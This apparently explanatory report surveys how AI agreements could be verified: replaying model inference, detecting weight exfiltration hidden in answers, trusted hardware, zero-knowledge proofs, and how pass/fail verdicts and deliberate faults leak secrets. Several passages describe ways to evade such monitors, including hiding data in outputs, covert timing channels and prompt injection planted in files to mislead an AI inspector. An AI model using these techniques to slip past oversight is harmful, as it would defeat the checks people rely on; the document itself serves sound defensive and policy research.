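The inspector replays the computation with the host's seed. Suppose the totals in the replay are 8.31 for "contract" and 8.30 for "agreement", but the host's record contains "agreement". The gap of 0.01 could easily come from rounding, while a gap of 3 would be suspicious. If both sides get the same token, the gap is zero. The inspector averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

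More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether they could catch a host that secretly served a version of a model with each weight stored in 4 bits instead of 16. The test separated the two versions almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A subtler way of saving memory took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect.

The test was weaker when the honest runs came from different types of chip. For the largest of the three models, with 30 billion weights, it failed to reliably detect the smallest changes, such as a slight increase in the randomness of the answers. It detected them when the replay used the same type of chip and software setup as the original. An inspector would therefore benefit from knowing exactly what hardware the host used.

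Replay is also faster than the original computation, by a factor of three to five according to Karvonen and colleagues. A model normally has to produce its tokens one after another, but the inspector already has the finished answer and can process all of its tokens at once.

The same approach can limit weight theft. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls a company's servers and hides stolen weights in a model's answers. A monitor flags tokens that ordinary noise is unlikely to explain. For a 30-billion-weight model, this reduced the data the attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. If the servers sent out 1 terabyte a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

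The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1%, but its list of contributions gives 0.01%. For a system that checks a million answers, a 1% rate could mean 10,000 false alarms, while 0.01% could mean 100. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, from October 2026, addresses the same threat.

Half a per cent is also a lot of data at a large data centre. Using the result from Rinberg and colleagues, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 chips at full capacity could still leak a 1-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the cheat controls every answer. In an inspection, the host already owns the model's weights, but it could use the same gap to send out the results of secret work. Cankaya and colleagues consider this by far the largest gap left in their design.

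### Matching every bit

The gap would close if the replay had to match exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that this is possible because most of the apparent noise is not random. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when the chips, the software setup and the batch size (the number of requests processed together) stayed the same. This did not require the special settings that usually enforce exact matches and slow the chips down. Different chips of the same type also gave identical results. The exceptions were some models with compressed weights, because their software added certain numbers in whatever order they arrived.

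The batch size is the only detail in the host's required records that changes from moment to moment. The host can log it as one whole number for each pass through the model.

Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how NVIDIA's AI chips round numbers, so that an inspector could replay the work without owning the same chips. He tested it on a model with 4 billion weights, made up of two alternating kinds of block. The program's results were identical to those of four types of NVIDIA chip for one kind of block, and it correctly reproduced all 71 million values he compared for the other.

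Exact replay can use rounding errors to detect hidden requests. If a host secretly added its own request to a batch, the errors in the other answers would usually change, and a replay at the declared batch size would not match them. But in Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped affecting how a model read prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, so an extra request at that stage would leave no trace in the results. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released software whose results never depend on batch size, which makes replay easier but removes this way of detecting extra requests.

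The imitation program has so far covered only NVIDIA chips and models that use all their weights for every token. Most leading models use only some of their weights for each token. Cankaya expects his method to work on these models too because they use the same arithmetic, but he has not yet shown this with the program.

He estimates that a daily check of 3,200 text sequences, averaging 6,000 tokens each, would need about three ordinary processors, or at least thirty once he allows for the overhead of imitating the chips. This check would have a 96% chance of catching a host that misreported 0.1% of its records. For much longer texts and ten times as many sequences, the estimate rises to at least 2,750 processors.

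That percentage assumes the false records are scattered at random. In Cankaya's example, the 3,200 sequences come from only 50 batches of 64. If the host falsified one entire batch in every thousand, the inspector would effectively make only 50 checks, and the chance of catching the host would fall to about 5% a day. Choosing single sequences from many batches would restore most of the protection, but if the batch size matters, the room would need the details of more batches.

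### A model that reads the files

Replay can show that the declared model wrote the summary, but not whether the agreement allowed the host to use the model for that purpose. Cankaya would have AI models inside the checking room judge that. He cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li, in which a language model read a chip's power, temperature and usage data, decided whether the chip was training a model or answering requests, and listed its evidence.

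*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a way for an AI system to read private files without passing them on. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a host trained a model on hospital records. An AI system on the inspector's side splits this into simpler questions, such as whether a certain folder contains patients' names. A second AI system reads the files and answers each question. According to Cankaya, it is allowed to give only one of four answers: true, false, unsure or error.

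The host can also insist on approving each question before the second system answers it. The protocol links the questions and answers in a chain of hashes, so anyone can detect later changes to the record. At the end, the host receives a proof that it followed the procedure, which it could use in a legal dispute.

The four answers serve the same purpose as the AVNG's lights, but they depend on a model's interpretation of text, which is much harder to check than a comparison with a threshold. A host could plant instructions in the files to mislead the model, a known weakness called prompt injection. It could also make the files so confusing that the model often answers "unsure", so the two sides would have to agree how many such answers to accept.

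*Agentic Witnessing* relies on trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that keep data hidden even from the computer's owner. Cankaya would run the software in the checking room rather than depend on this protection, because he doubts that rival states would trust commercial chipmakers to resist pressure from their own governments.

### Why training is harder to check

A few hundred chips can answer requests on their own, so a tap on their outside link records the requests and answers that inspectors most need. If inspectors draw one boundary around the thousands of chips in a large training run, the taps record the training data going in and the finished model coming out, but little of what happens in between.

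The alternative is to tap the links inside the boundary as well. These links carry so much data that Cankaya would record only random samples. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is studying whether the fastest optical links would still work reliably with taps attached.

Replaying training also takes more computation. A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights might train on 4 million tokens in each step. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it, so replaying one step would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is nearly two-thirds of Cankaya's estimate for a whole day's inference check on a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token. The room would also need the exact weights from before that step, whereas an inference service uses the same weights for every request.

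Exact matching is harder too. Some of the software that adjusts the weights adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, so a second run cannot reliably reproduce its rounding errors. Cankaya reports that more predictable software exists and that developers of leading models already prefer it because it makes training more stable. But his experiments covered only inference.

### What people have built

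Nobody has built the whole system. Its parts are at very different stages.

| Part | What exists |
|---|---|
| Complete architecture | A draft design |
| Secure Gateway Device | A design and a software simulation |
| Checking room | A design, with CIVET and TRIS as nuclear precedents |
| Replay within a statistical bound | Public software, tested on models with up to 30 billion weights |
| Exact replay of inference | Experiments on several models, and an imitation program tested on one small model |
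| Replay of training | No results in the replay papers discussed here |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Working prototypes, too slow for routine use on every request |
| AI models as inspectors | A demonstration and a protocol |

The simulated Secure Gateway Device handled about 39 megabits a second, while the data centre with 100,000 chips would send out about 320,000 megabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues would close this gap with faster hardware and many devices running in parallel. They note that commercial taps already record high-speed traffic for stock exchanges, where regulators need complete trading records. Those taps were designed for a market with a trusted regulator, and their owners did not have to protect them against a rival state.

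The statistical replay is closest to practical use. Karvonen and colleagues released an add-on for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and tried their method on outside companies that serve an open model. An inspector could do the same today for any model with public weights, but a secret model would have to be replayed somewhere like the checking room.

Cankaya and colleagues suggest starting with one AI server, one gateway and one checking server. This would test whether the parts work together, much as the Los Alamos demonstration did for plutonium in 2000. It would be a weaker test of security, because a state could secretly build a copy of the system, practise defeating it, and attempt the real attack only once its method worked reliably.

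## Whose chips the checking equipment can run on

The old Apple processor in Princeton's second barrier has 4,237 transistors, few enough for an examiner to account for them all. A checking room that replays a frontier model needs AI chips, which have billions of transistors, too many to examine one by one. A handful of companies design most AI chips, so the inspector's equipment may contain the same chips as the data centre it is checking.

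Engineers have proposed four ways to deal with the question of whose chips the checking equipment can run on. The first is to rely on security features that chipmakers already sell. The second is to attach a specially built guard processor to every AI chip. The third is for each side to bring its own chips and compare the results. The fourth is to replace the inspector's computers with mathematical proofs. The choice depends partly on how much someone can learn by examining a chip.

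### What examining a chip can show

A chip begins as a written description of a circuit, which design software turns into a drawing with many layers. According to Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, the factory prints those layers one at a time, using building blocks that it supplies to the designers. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the circuit, mainly in the early stages of design and manufacture.

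Examiners can read the circuit description at the design stage and, if the circuit is small, prove mathematically that its logic matches a specification. But designers license many ready-made blocks from other companies, and an expert interviewed in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* says there is little transparency about the security of those blocks.

Examiners can check fabrication by picking finished chips at random, scanning them and comparing the scans with the design drawing, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests for a processor with a published design. A scan can reveal extra wires or transistors, but some altered chips still match the drawing. Cankaya cites a demonstration in which researchers changed only the impurities that control how silicon conducts electricity, which is nearly impossible to detect even with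 an electron microscope. Someone could also substitute a different piece of silicon when assembling the chip's package.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the checks available at both stages and concludes that no single technique protects well enough against a highly capable adversary. Cankaya and colleagues, who rely on that survey, add that a software update cannot repair such a flaw once the chip is in use.

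Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips that would do the most damage if altered. They also want neutral authorities to do the checks, and ways of sharing data that protect manufacturers' secrets. This recreates the original inspection problem inside the factory, because the chipmaker, like the host of an inspection, has secrets to protect.

The danger may be smaller than these findings suggest. HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* notes that nobody has conclusively documented a hardware Trojan in practical use. However, a well-hidden Trojan would leave little evidence, and a state trying to defeat a treaty would have more reason to plant one than an ordinary criminal would.

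### Relying on the chipmaker

Many chips can already report what they are running, a feature called attestation. As dotmagazine (2026) describes it, a customer's computer requests a report from an AI chip before sending it anything sensitive. The chip returns a signed document containing its built-in software version, the state of its protected area and a hash of the model's weights. The customer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the contents with the expected values.

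Confidential computing provides a protected area that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. Combined with attestation, it could form an information barrier. The host and the inspector would agree on a checking program, and the host would load it into the protected area with the secret records. The inspector would use attestation to confirm that the agreed program was running, then accept its signed result.

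Petrie and Aarne report that two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, are developing similar methods to document how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's method, keys stored in the main processor and the AI chip sign a record of the software on the machine, and another key signs the data and code that the developer loads later. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures.

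All of this depends on the company that made the chip. If an American chip ran the check in a Chinese data centre, American inspectors might accept the manufacturer's signature, but the Chinese host would worry that the company had built in a backdoor for the American government. If Chinese inspectors visited an American data centre, they would have to accept an American company's signature as evidence about an American host.

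Confidential computing is also usually meant for a less demanding task, letting customers who rent a computer keep secrets from the company that runs it. A treaty host owns the chips, can study them for years and may have help from government laboratories. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA's version was still an early release in April 2025. It covered only one server at a time, and NVIDIA did not claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Researchers also sometimes find that protected areas have serious flaws that an attacker could exploit without touching the hardware.

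A signed report shows that a particular program ran in a protected area. It doesn't stop the host from running something else outside that area, or on another chip. Petrie and Aarne think these features may be secure enough for domestic regulation, because a company would find it hard to hide a large effort to defeat them. They see the features as a stopgap for use between rival states, combined with measures that reveal tampering, extra sensors and national intelligence.

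Commercial features have the advantage that they already exist. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) called them a patchwork and proposed extending them to a whole data centre, along with adding tamper-evident cameras and verifiable controls on who enters. He pointed out that this needs precise standards as well as new technology, because a property has to be defined before governments can make an agreement about it.

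### A guard processor on every chip

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a small processor that monitors an AI chip from inside a sealed enclosure. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) proposed the idea. A three-part series, beginning with *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), worked it out in more detail.

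The guarantee processor reads data about the chip's work, checks it against agreed rules and issues a signed certificate. It is similar to the AVNG, but with a certificate instead of lights. The processor also has to satisfy both sides. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) says the chip's owner must be able to trust that the device will not compromise the owner's secrets. It divides the question of feasibility into six smaller problems, some of which are unsolved.

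Petrie and Aarne favour putting the guarantee processor in the network card, which handles data passing between a server and the wider network. The AI chip's software would declare each step of the computation, and the guarantee processor would recompute random pieces to check the declaration. Nobody would then need to trust the AI chip or know its internal workings.

Ideally, the guarantee processor would be fast enough to keep up with one of the 192 computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, which provides about 0.5% of the chip's capacity. If an AI chip had 100 billion transistors and the number of transistors needed grew in proportion to speed, the guarantee processor would need about 500 million. That is small for AI hardware, but more than 100,000 times the number in the old Apple processor.

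Petrie and Aarne suggest three ways to make such a processor trustworthy. Its designers could publish the design, so that examiners could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They could use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. An FPGA's uniform structure is easier to check, and changing the configuration would make many Trojans impractical. Or they could fit three processors from different manufacturers and accept the result that the majority produce.

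The enclosure is at least as difficult. In April 2025, only four devices on sale had the highest American rating for physical protection of security hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, but it was unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a state. An AI chip can also give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape from the sealed case. If nobody may open the enclosure for repairs, operators also need spare chips inside it. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 AI chips, training stopped 466 times in 54 days, often because of faulty hardware.

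Unlike a network tap, FlexHEG could control what a chip does in the future. For example, a chip could stop working unless it received a new licence every few months. An agreed number of parties, such as three governments out of five, would have to sign any change to the rules. To maintain this control, the enclosure would have to disable the chip permanently if someone broke in, because evidence of tampering would not deter a host that had openly left the agreement. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could also hide a function in the device to sabotage a rival's chips.

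They estimate that an outside team could develop a working version for between $10 million and $100 million. As a rough guide, they would accept an increase of 1–2% in a data centre's cost in typical cases, and up to 20% with strong political support. If the equipment were easy to fit to existing chips, deployment could take two to four years. Building it into new chips would take longer, an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years. That allows one to four years to change the designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier work.

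Their goal was large-scale deployment by 2027. Counting from April 2025, the integrated version would arrive between the end of 2028 and early 2033.

Even then, Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they cannot estimate the cost per chip. They argue that cheating only has to be expensive and risky enough to deter most violators. If tampering cost $10,000 per chip, a figure invented for illustration, tampering with 10,000 chips would cost $100 million. A large state could afford that, so it would have to be deterred mainly by the risk that inspectors would notice.

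### Two sets of chips and a piece of glass

Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* proposes a method called "watching the watchers", which avoids a shared processor. Each side would bring chips it trusts, and they would check one another.

Optical fibre makes data easy to copy. Fusing two glass fibres together makes a splitter, in which some of the light in one fibre leaks into the other so that both carry the same signal. The splitter has no transistors or software, and an examiner can check it under a microscope. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, also has no digital logic. Both sides still have to trust these parts, but they are much easier to inspect than a processor.

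The checking room needs fast chips as well as trustworthy ones. Cankaya therefore gives each side a small, simple processor, the instructor, which supervises untrusted AI chips called executors. The instructor sends an executor the inputs to a computation but withholds the result that the host recorded, because a rigged executor could return that result without doing any work. Without it, the executor's easiest way to pass is to compute the answer correctly.

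The chip that does the replay should not see the expected result, because a rigged chip could simply approve it. The fast method of replay conflicts with this requirement because it gives the chip the finished text. In Cankaya's example, the host also records some of the model's internal numbers, which the chip has to reproduce without seeing them. The replay can then stay fast, but the host would have to record more data for each check.

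Suppose the room has checked a chatbot's answer and found nothing wrong. The verdict leaves as follows:

1. The instructors belonging to the host, the inspector and a third party each compare their executors' result with the host's record, and each writes the same short message, such as the hash that the inspector selected.
2. Splitters copy each message to the other instructors. If any message differs, nothing leaves the room.
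3. The inspector's instructor sends the agreed message along a fibre to a forwarding device that belongs to the host. The forwarder converts the light into an electrical signal, then sends it on as new light, at a time that doesn't depend on when the message arrived.
4. A splitter after the forwarder returns a copy to the inspector's instructor, which checks that the host has not changed anything.
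5. The same message goes to both the host and the inspector.

The forwarder is there because the inspector's device could leak secrets even in a correct message, by encoding them in tiny delays or in the colour of the light. Cankaya cites research that found delays between packets on a busy 1-gigabit-a-second link could carry up to 81,913 bits a second. At that speed, a megabyte of secret code would leak in under two minutes. The checking room would send far fewer messages, but Cankaya considers even a leak of a few bits potentially serious.

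The same distrust applies to the random numbers that the gateway at the edge of the data centre needs for some network messages, because a side that chose them could use them to hide information. Each side therefore commits to a number by handing over its hash. Both sides then reveal their numbers and combine them. If the host picks 0110 and the inspector picks 1010, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match gives 1100. Neither side could have arranged that result in advance. TRIS generated its key in a similar way.

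Cankaya's target is for the retrofit to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The optical parts and most of the electronics are already on sale, though the instructors might need custom-designed FPGAs. An academic design called TrustGuard is a precedent for the instructor. It uses a small circuit to check the output of a large, untrusted processor before releasing it. Its developers built a prototype on an FPGA from 3,543 lines of circuit description, which is short enough to make mathematical verification realistic.

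The inspector's device could still leak information if it were rigged to give a wrong verdict, which would block the release and send the inspector one bit. Cankaya would limit how many such faults the two sides tolerate. The limit would have to be strict, because the inspector may also learn which check failed. If so, one fault among 1,000 checks can convey about 10 bits, so 26 faults could leak a 256-bit encryption key.

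Cankaya also does not settle how a device should raise an alarm. If the inspector's instructor detects that the forwarder has changed a verdict, it has to alert the inspector, but it can only send messages through the forwarder. A separate alarm line would give it another way to leak secrets. The power supply could also leak secrets, as it could in the AVNG.

The method would fail if all the processors had the same weakness. Independent suppliers may be available for the instructors, which are simple, but are harder to find for the executors, because NVIDIA designs most AI chips and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them. This makes it especially important that executors have no access to the expected result.

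### Proofs instead of an inspector's computer

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the inspector's equipment from the room where the secrets are. For AI, the statement to prove has the form

C(x, w) = y

C is the computation, such as one pass through a model. The public input is x, the public output is y, and w is everything secret, including the weights. The host proves that it knows some w that makes the equation true. If x includes the hash that the host handed over earlier, the proof can also show that the weights match that hash. The inspector can check the proof on any computer without access to w.

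Cryptographic zero-knowledge proofs, unlike the physical zero-knowledge methods for warheads, require no measurement and no trusted detector, but they are slow. An early system, ZKML, took about an hour on 128 processor cores to prove one result from a model with 81 million weights. The 2024 system zkLLM was a big improvement, taking 803 seconds to prove one pass of a far larger model. But the pass itself takes about 5 × 10¹³ operations, or about a third of a second at half the chip's rated speed, so the proof took more than 2,000 times as long.

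In zkLLM's tests, proving time rose roughly with the square root of the number of weights. Cankaya calculates that if this pattern continued, a model 100 times as large would need only ten times as long, or 8,030 seconds per pass.

Training is much harder to prove. VeriLoRA, a system for a light form of fine-tuning, took about 250 seconds to prove one step on a 13-billion-weight model, and a frontier training run can involve millions of larger steps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* put the overhead of proving training at a factor of about 500,000.

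*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, argues that this obstacle comes from trying to prove everything. In their protocol, the host publishes hashes of its training plan, data and starting weights. During training, its chips also hash selected intermediate results. The auditor later picks a training step at random, and the host repeats it on its own chips. A special program then proves that the repeated values match the earlier hashes and that a random sample of the calculations is correct.

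The program never repeats the whole step. Like the random checks of records, it would catch widespread falsification but probably miss a single false calculation among millions. The program also checks the chips' actual rounded arithmetic, which earlier systems replaced with whole-number arithmetic.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of a training run. Most of the extra cost comes from making the chips give exactly repeatable results. They measured that part at 1.6–8.2%, but only on eight chips, with a model of 7 billion weights. The 2–10% estimate excludes the cost of generating the proofs, so it cannot be compared directly with zkLLM's 803 seconds.

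They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, around mid-2029, and list 13 open problems. The design does not yet cover models that use only some of their weights for each token, later training by reinforcement learning, or one common way of dividing a model's layers among chips. Making that division method exactly repeatable with current software would cut the communication speed between the chips by 64–89%.

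Mathematics can replace the computer that judges the evidence, but the proposal still needs hardware that gives the inspector some reason to believe the evidence came from the chips. If all the hashes came from the host, the host could invent a consistent record of a training run that never happened. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore want an auditor's tap on the links between servers. They would accept a network card with attestation at first, but consider it weaker against a well-resourced adversary.

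### The dispute over a shared chip

| Approach | What the two sides must trust | Cost | Readiness | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial security features | The chipmaker and its government | Mostly software and standards | On sale, but a patchwork | Physical tampering by the host |
| FlexHEG | A guarantee processor and its enclosure | $10–100 million to develop | Design, about 2 to 8 years from wide use | Tampering by a state, or flaws planted in the design |
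| Paired processors | Their own chips, the glass parts and the guards | Target below 10% of the monitored hardware | Design, with the gateway simulated in software | A flaw common to all the chips, or a leak by the inspector's device |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics and whatever records the evidence | For training, an estimated 2–10% plus the proofs | Slow prototypes for inference, a proposal for full training runs | Speed, and evidence from outside the proof |

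Cankaya recommends that researchers strongly de-prioritise developing AI chips and general-purpose processors that rival states could both trust. One reason is the nuclear record. The other is that he wants a system governments could install within weeks or months, and a new chip takes years.

Supporters of shared hardware have a broader purpose. Ammann and Dalrymple argue in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* that it could let countries export AI chips widely while keeping detailed guarantees about how buyers use them. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that its most distinctive advantages are in international governance. A guarantee processor could also monitor a training run from the inside, where taps at the edge reveal little, and could block forbidden work instead of reporting it later.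 Cankaya's system does not block work, and it relies on guarded buildings.

Cankaya's alternative also needs trustworthy chips, although each side only has to trust its own. He accepts that making a processor secure enough for even one country's security agencies can take years and expensive infrastructure. Another expert in *Chip Backdoors* points out that spies can work in domestic factories too, so manufacturing at home doesn't guarantee that a chip is secure. Countries without a chip industry would have to depend on an ally.

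Still, the paired design depends less on any single chip being trustworthy. To produce a false verdict, an attacker would have to compromise processors from several suppliers and make them all give the same wrong answer. That makes the design a more realistic basis for an agreement in the next few years than a chip that both sides have to accept as flawless.

The two camps overlap, because Petrie and Aarne's three processors from different manufacturers also check one another. The camps differ on what should happen when one processor disagrees with the others. Suppose each processor errs in one check out of 1,000, independently of the others, and the room makes 1,000 checks a day. Cankaya's rule that all must agree would block about three verdicts a day. A majority vote would give a wrong verdict only about once a year, but two colluding processors could outvote the third. Rival states would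 probably prefer blocked verdicts to the risk of collusion.

A shared processor might also be useful inside the paired design. Under Ilhan and colleagues' approach, the instructors should get the strictest examination because they are small and their failure would be especially serious. A neutral authority could inspect a few simple designs far more thoroughly than a data centre's AI chips. An open guarantee processor like the one Petrie and Aarne propose could be one of these designs, with each side's own processor still checking its answers.

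## What a pass or fail answer gives away and what it leaves open

Even if the checking equipment works and neither side has tampered with it, the host still has to decide how many answers it can safely give. The inspector also has to decide what a fail answer proves.

### Four answers and a secret mass

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. It carries less if the inspector could have guessed it. If the inspector expects a yes with probability p, the average information in the answer is

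H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A pass or fail answer gives an inspector one bit of information on average if a pass was 50% likely beforehand, but only 0.08 bits if it was 99% likely. In the American demonstration, a green light for a real pit revealed nothing new about its mass, because the 500-gram minimum was already public.

An inspector who could choose the threshold would learn far more. Take an invented component with 3,250 grams of plutonium, and suppose the inspector knows only that the mass is between 2,000 and 3,600 grams. That range contains sixteen steps of 100 grams, and each question can halve it:

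| Question | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| Is it above 2,800 g? | Yes | 2,800–3,600 g |
| Is it above 3,200 g? | Yes | 3,200–3,600 g |
| Is it above 3,400 g? | No | 3,200–3,400 g |
| Is it above 3,300 g? | No | 3,200–3,300 g |

Four pass or fail answers narrow the mass to one sixteenth of the original range. Six more would narrow it to less than 2 grams, if the machine were that accurate. In general, n answers divide the range by 2ⁿ.

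A fixed threshold stops this search, but measurement errors allow a slower one. In the earlier example of a 2,100-gram container and a 2,000-gram threshold, a standard error of 100 grams made the container fail 16% of the time. An inspector who knows the standard error and sees 16 failures in 100 measurements can estimate the mass at about 2,100 grams, give or take 15. The two sides therefore need to limit the number of measurements as well as fix the threshold. Setting the threshold far below the true mass also helps, because the item then almost never fails and the inspector learns very little from the answers.

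### Bits from a data centre

A model's weights are too large to leak through pass or fail answers. A model with 100 billion two-byte weights contains 1.6 trillion bits. If an inspector received 10,000 answers a day and could turn each into one bit of the model, copying it would take more than 400,000 years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also contrasts one bit with the terabytes needed for a big model, but warns that even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or some customers' data.

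Other secrets are much smaller. A 256-bit encryption key takes 256 pass or fail answers to leak. A single answer could confirm that a company trained its model on a particular database, or that a particular official used a chatbot on a certain day. Cankaya is therefore stricter about leaks from the checking room, where the inspector's own devices handle secret data, than about leaks from the host's servers.

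How much pass or fail answers reveal depends largely on who writes the questions. An inspector who could run any program in the room could learn a key one digit at a time, by asking whether the first digit is a 1, then asking about the second. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that both sides approve a program that lets the inspector's tests run a model but not read its individual weights.

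The host could demand to see every test question in advance, but it could then train its model to pass. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, adds that the questions themselves may be dangerous, since a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may contain some of that knowledge. A reasonable compromise is to fix the program and the form of the answer in advance but hide the individual questions from the host. Harack describes a demonstration by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined in which the parties inspected the code together but kept their data secret from one another.

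Answers that are harmless individually can also reveal sensitive information together. If an inspector learned every day whether a certain data centre had trained a model, the answers would total only 365 bits a year but would form a calendar of the company's training runs. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that a series of reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of breakdowns could reveal how reliable a country's computers are. An inspector could combine the answers with satellite images and job advertisements, or store them until better software can analyse them. Reporting once a quarter would reduce the calendar to four bits a year, but a violation could then go unreported for three months.

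### Faults that carry a message

A device can also send information by failing. In Cankaya's checking room, the computers release a verdict only if they agree. If the inspector's computer were rigged, it could give a wrong result on purpose, and the missing verdict would convey at least one bit. Because equipment also fails by accident, Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a tolerated fault rate, or fault budget, and to treat a higher rate as suspicious. He does not suggest a figure, and he lists the acceptable leakage from failures and retries as an open question.

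Suppose the room makes 10,000 checks a day and an untampered device has one fault in 100,000 checks. That is 3.65 million checks and 36 or 37 faults a year. Chance alone would shift the yearly number by about 6, so a limit of 55 would almost never flag an untampered device. A rigged device could add 18 deliberate faults in an average year and stay within the limit.

There are about 2³⁴⁰ ways to choose 18 checks out of 3.65 million. If the inspector could see which checks failed, a sender who chose the failures could in principle convey about 340 bits, more than a 256-bit key. Genuine faults would garble part of the message, but the sender could compensate with some repetition. If the room released only one combined verdict a day, the sender could choose only which days failed, and the maximum would fall to about 100 bits. The inspector would also have more trouble finding the cause of a failure.

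A dishonest host could use the same budget to hide violations. It could make its computer give a different answer whenever the others found a violation, then blame a fault. Suppose five requests in a million break the rules in Cankaya's reference fleet, which answers 17 billion requests a day. That is 85,000 forbidden requests a day, but 10,000 random daily checks would find only about 18 a year, and the host could block all 18 within the budget. The two sides can't ignore a fault just because the total is still below the limit. They would have to repeat every failed check and find the cause of any disagreement that recurred.

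### A false alarm every ten days

The computers can also give the same wrong answer. If one check in 100,000 wrongly reports a violation, a data centre that runs 10,000 checks a day will get a red light about every ten days even if its host is innocent. Under a treaty that covered 100 such data centres, there would be about ten false alarms a day.

A false alarm rate of one in 100,000 is optimistic for any check that involves judgement. Random hardware errors are rarer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites studies that found up to about thirty memory errors per billion device-hours. At that rate, 100 devices would have one error every 38 years. Most false alarms would probably come from software misclassifying harmless conversations. If it did so once in 1,000 conversations, a single data centre would have ten false alarms a day.

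Cankaya uses the term "attribution problem" for the difficulty of telling a fault from a violation. Cheating becomes less risky if a host can blame a malfunction for every alarm, but if the inspector treats every alarm as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous evidence.

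His case for deterrence uses a rule from cryptography, that cheating does not pay if

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

An alarm that the host can explain away should not count as detection. If a violation has a 95% chance of causing an alarm, but the parties agree that a violation occurred in only one in five of those cases, the effective chance of detection is 19%.

Counting alarms can help reveal cheating, but only slowly. Suppose cheating doubles the average from three alarms in 30 days to six. An honest host would get six or more by chance in about one month out of twelve, so a single bad month is weak evidence of cheating. Over a year, the difference between about 37 alarms and 73 would be unmistakable, but a forbidden training run could be over by then. As Daley points out, a system that detects the run only after someone has trained and copied the model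 provides information too late to serve as a warning.

### What each further step reveals

An inspector would want to see the record that set off an alarm to find the cause, but the barrier is meant to hide that record. The American plutonium prototypes had a similar problem with faults that nobody could diagnose in secure mode. AI inspectors would have one advantage, because the stored record and its hash let both sides return to exactly the same evidence.

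They could then take several steps, each of which settles a different kind of doubt and reveals something different:

| Step | What it can settle | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the check | Whether the fault was random | One more answer |
| Use a third party's computer and program | Whether one side's equipment is faulty or biased | One more answer, though another party's machine handles the secret |
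| Ask the host to explain | Simple misunderstandings | Whatever the host chooses to disclose |
| Check more records from the same place | Whether the problem is widespread | Many answers about one project or customer |
| Release a longer result | What kind of violation it was | Possibly kilobytes of secret data |
| Let people read the record | Most disputes about what it means | The record itself |
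| Turn off the chips | Nothing directly, but it stops any violation on those chips | Little, at a high economic cost |

Most of these steps come from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which proposes starting with a request for clarification. Cankaya's design already includes a third party's computer.

Repeating a check removes nearly all false alarms caused by random faults. If each check independently had a one-in-100,000 chance of a false alarm, an innocent record would fail twice only about once in 2,700 years. But a program that misread a conversation the first time will probably misread it again. A separately written program might not, and if it repeated one mistake in ten, people would have three or four false alarms a year to examine at each data centre.

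Those few cases are difficult because people remember what they read, which is why Sastre wanted a machine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests starting with the host's own employees, who may already have access to the material, and letting the inspector's staff read the host's code only as a last step. This protects the secret for longer, but the employees may lie for their employer. The paper also suggests partial penalties for ambiguous violations, so that a host cannot commit many small ones unpunished.

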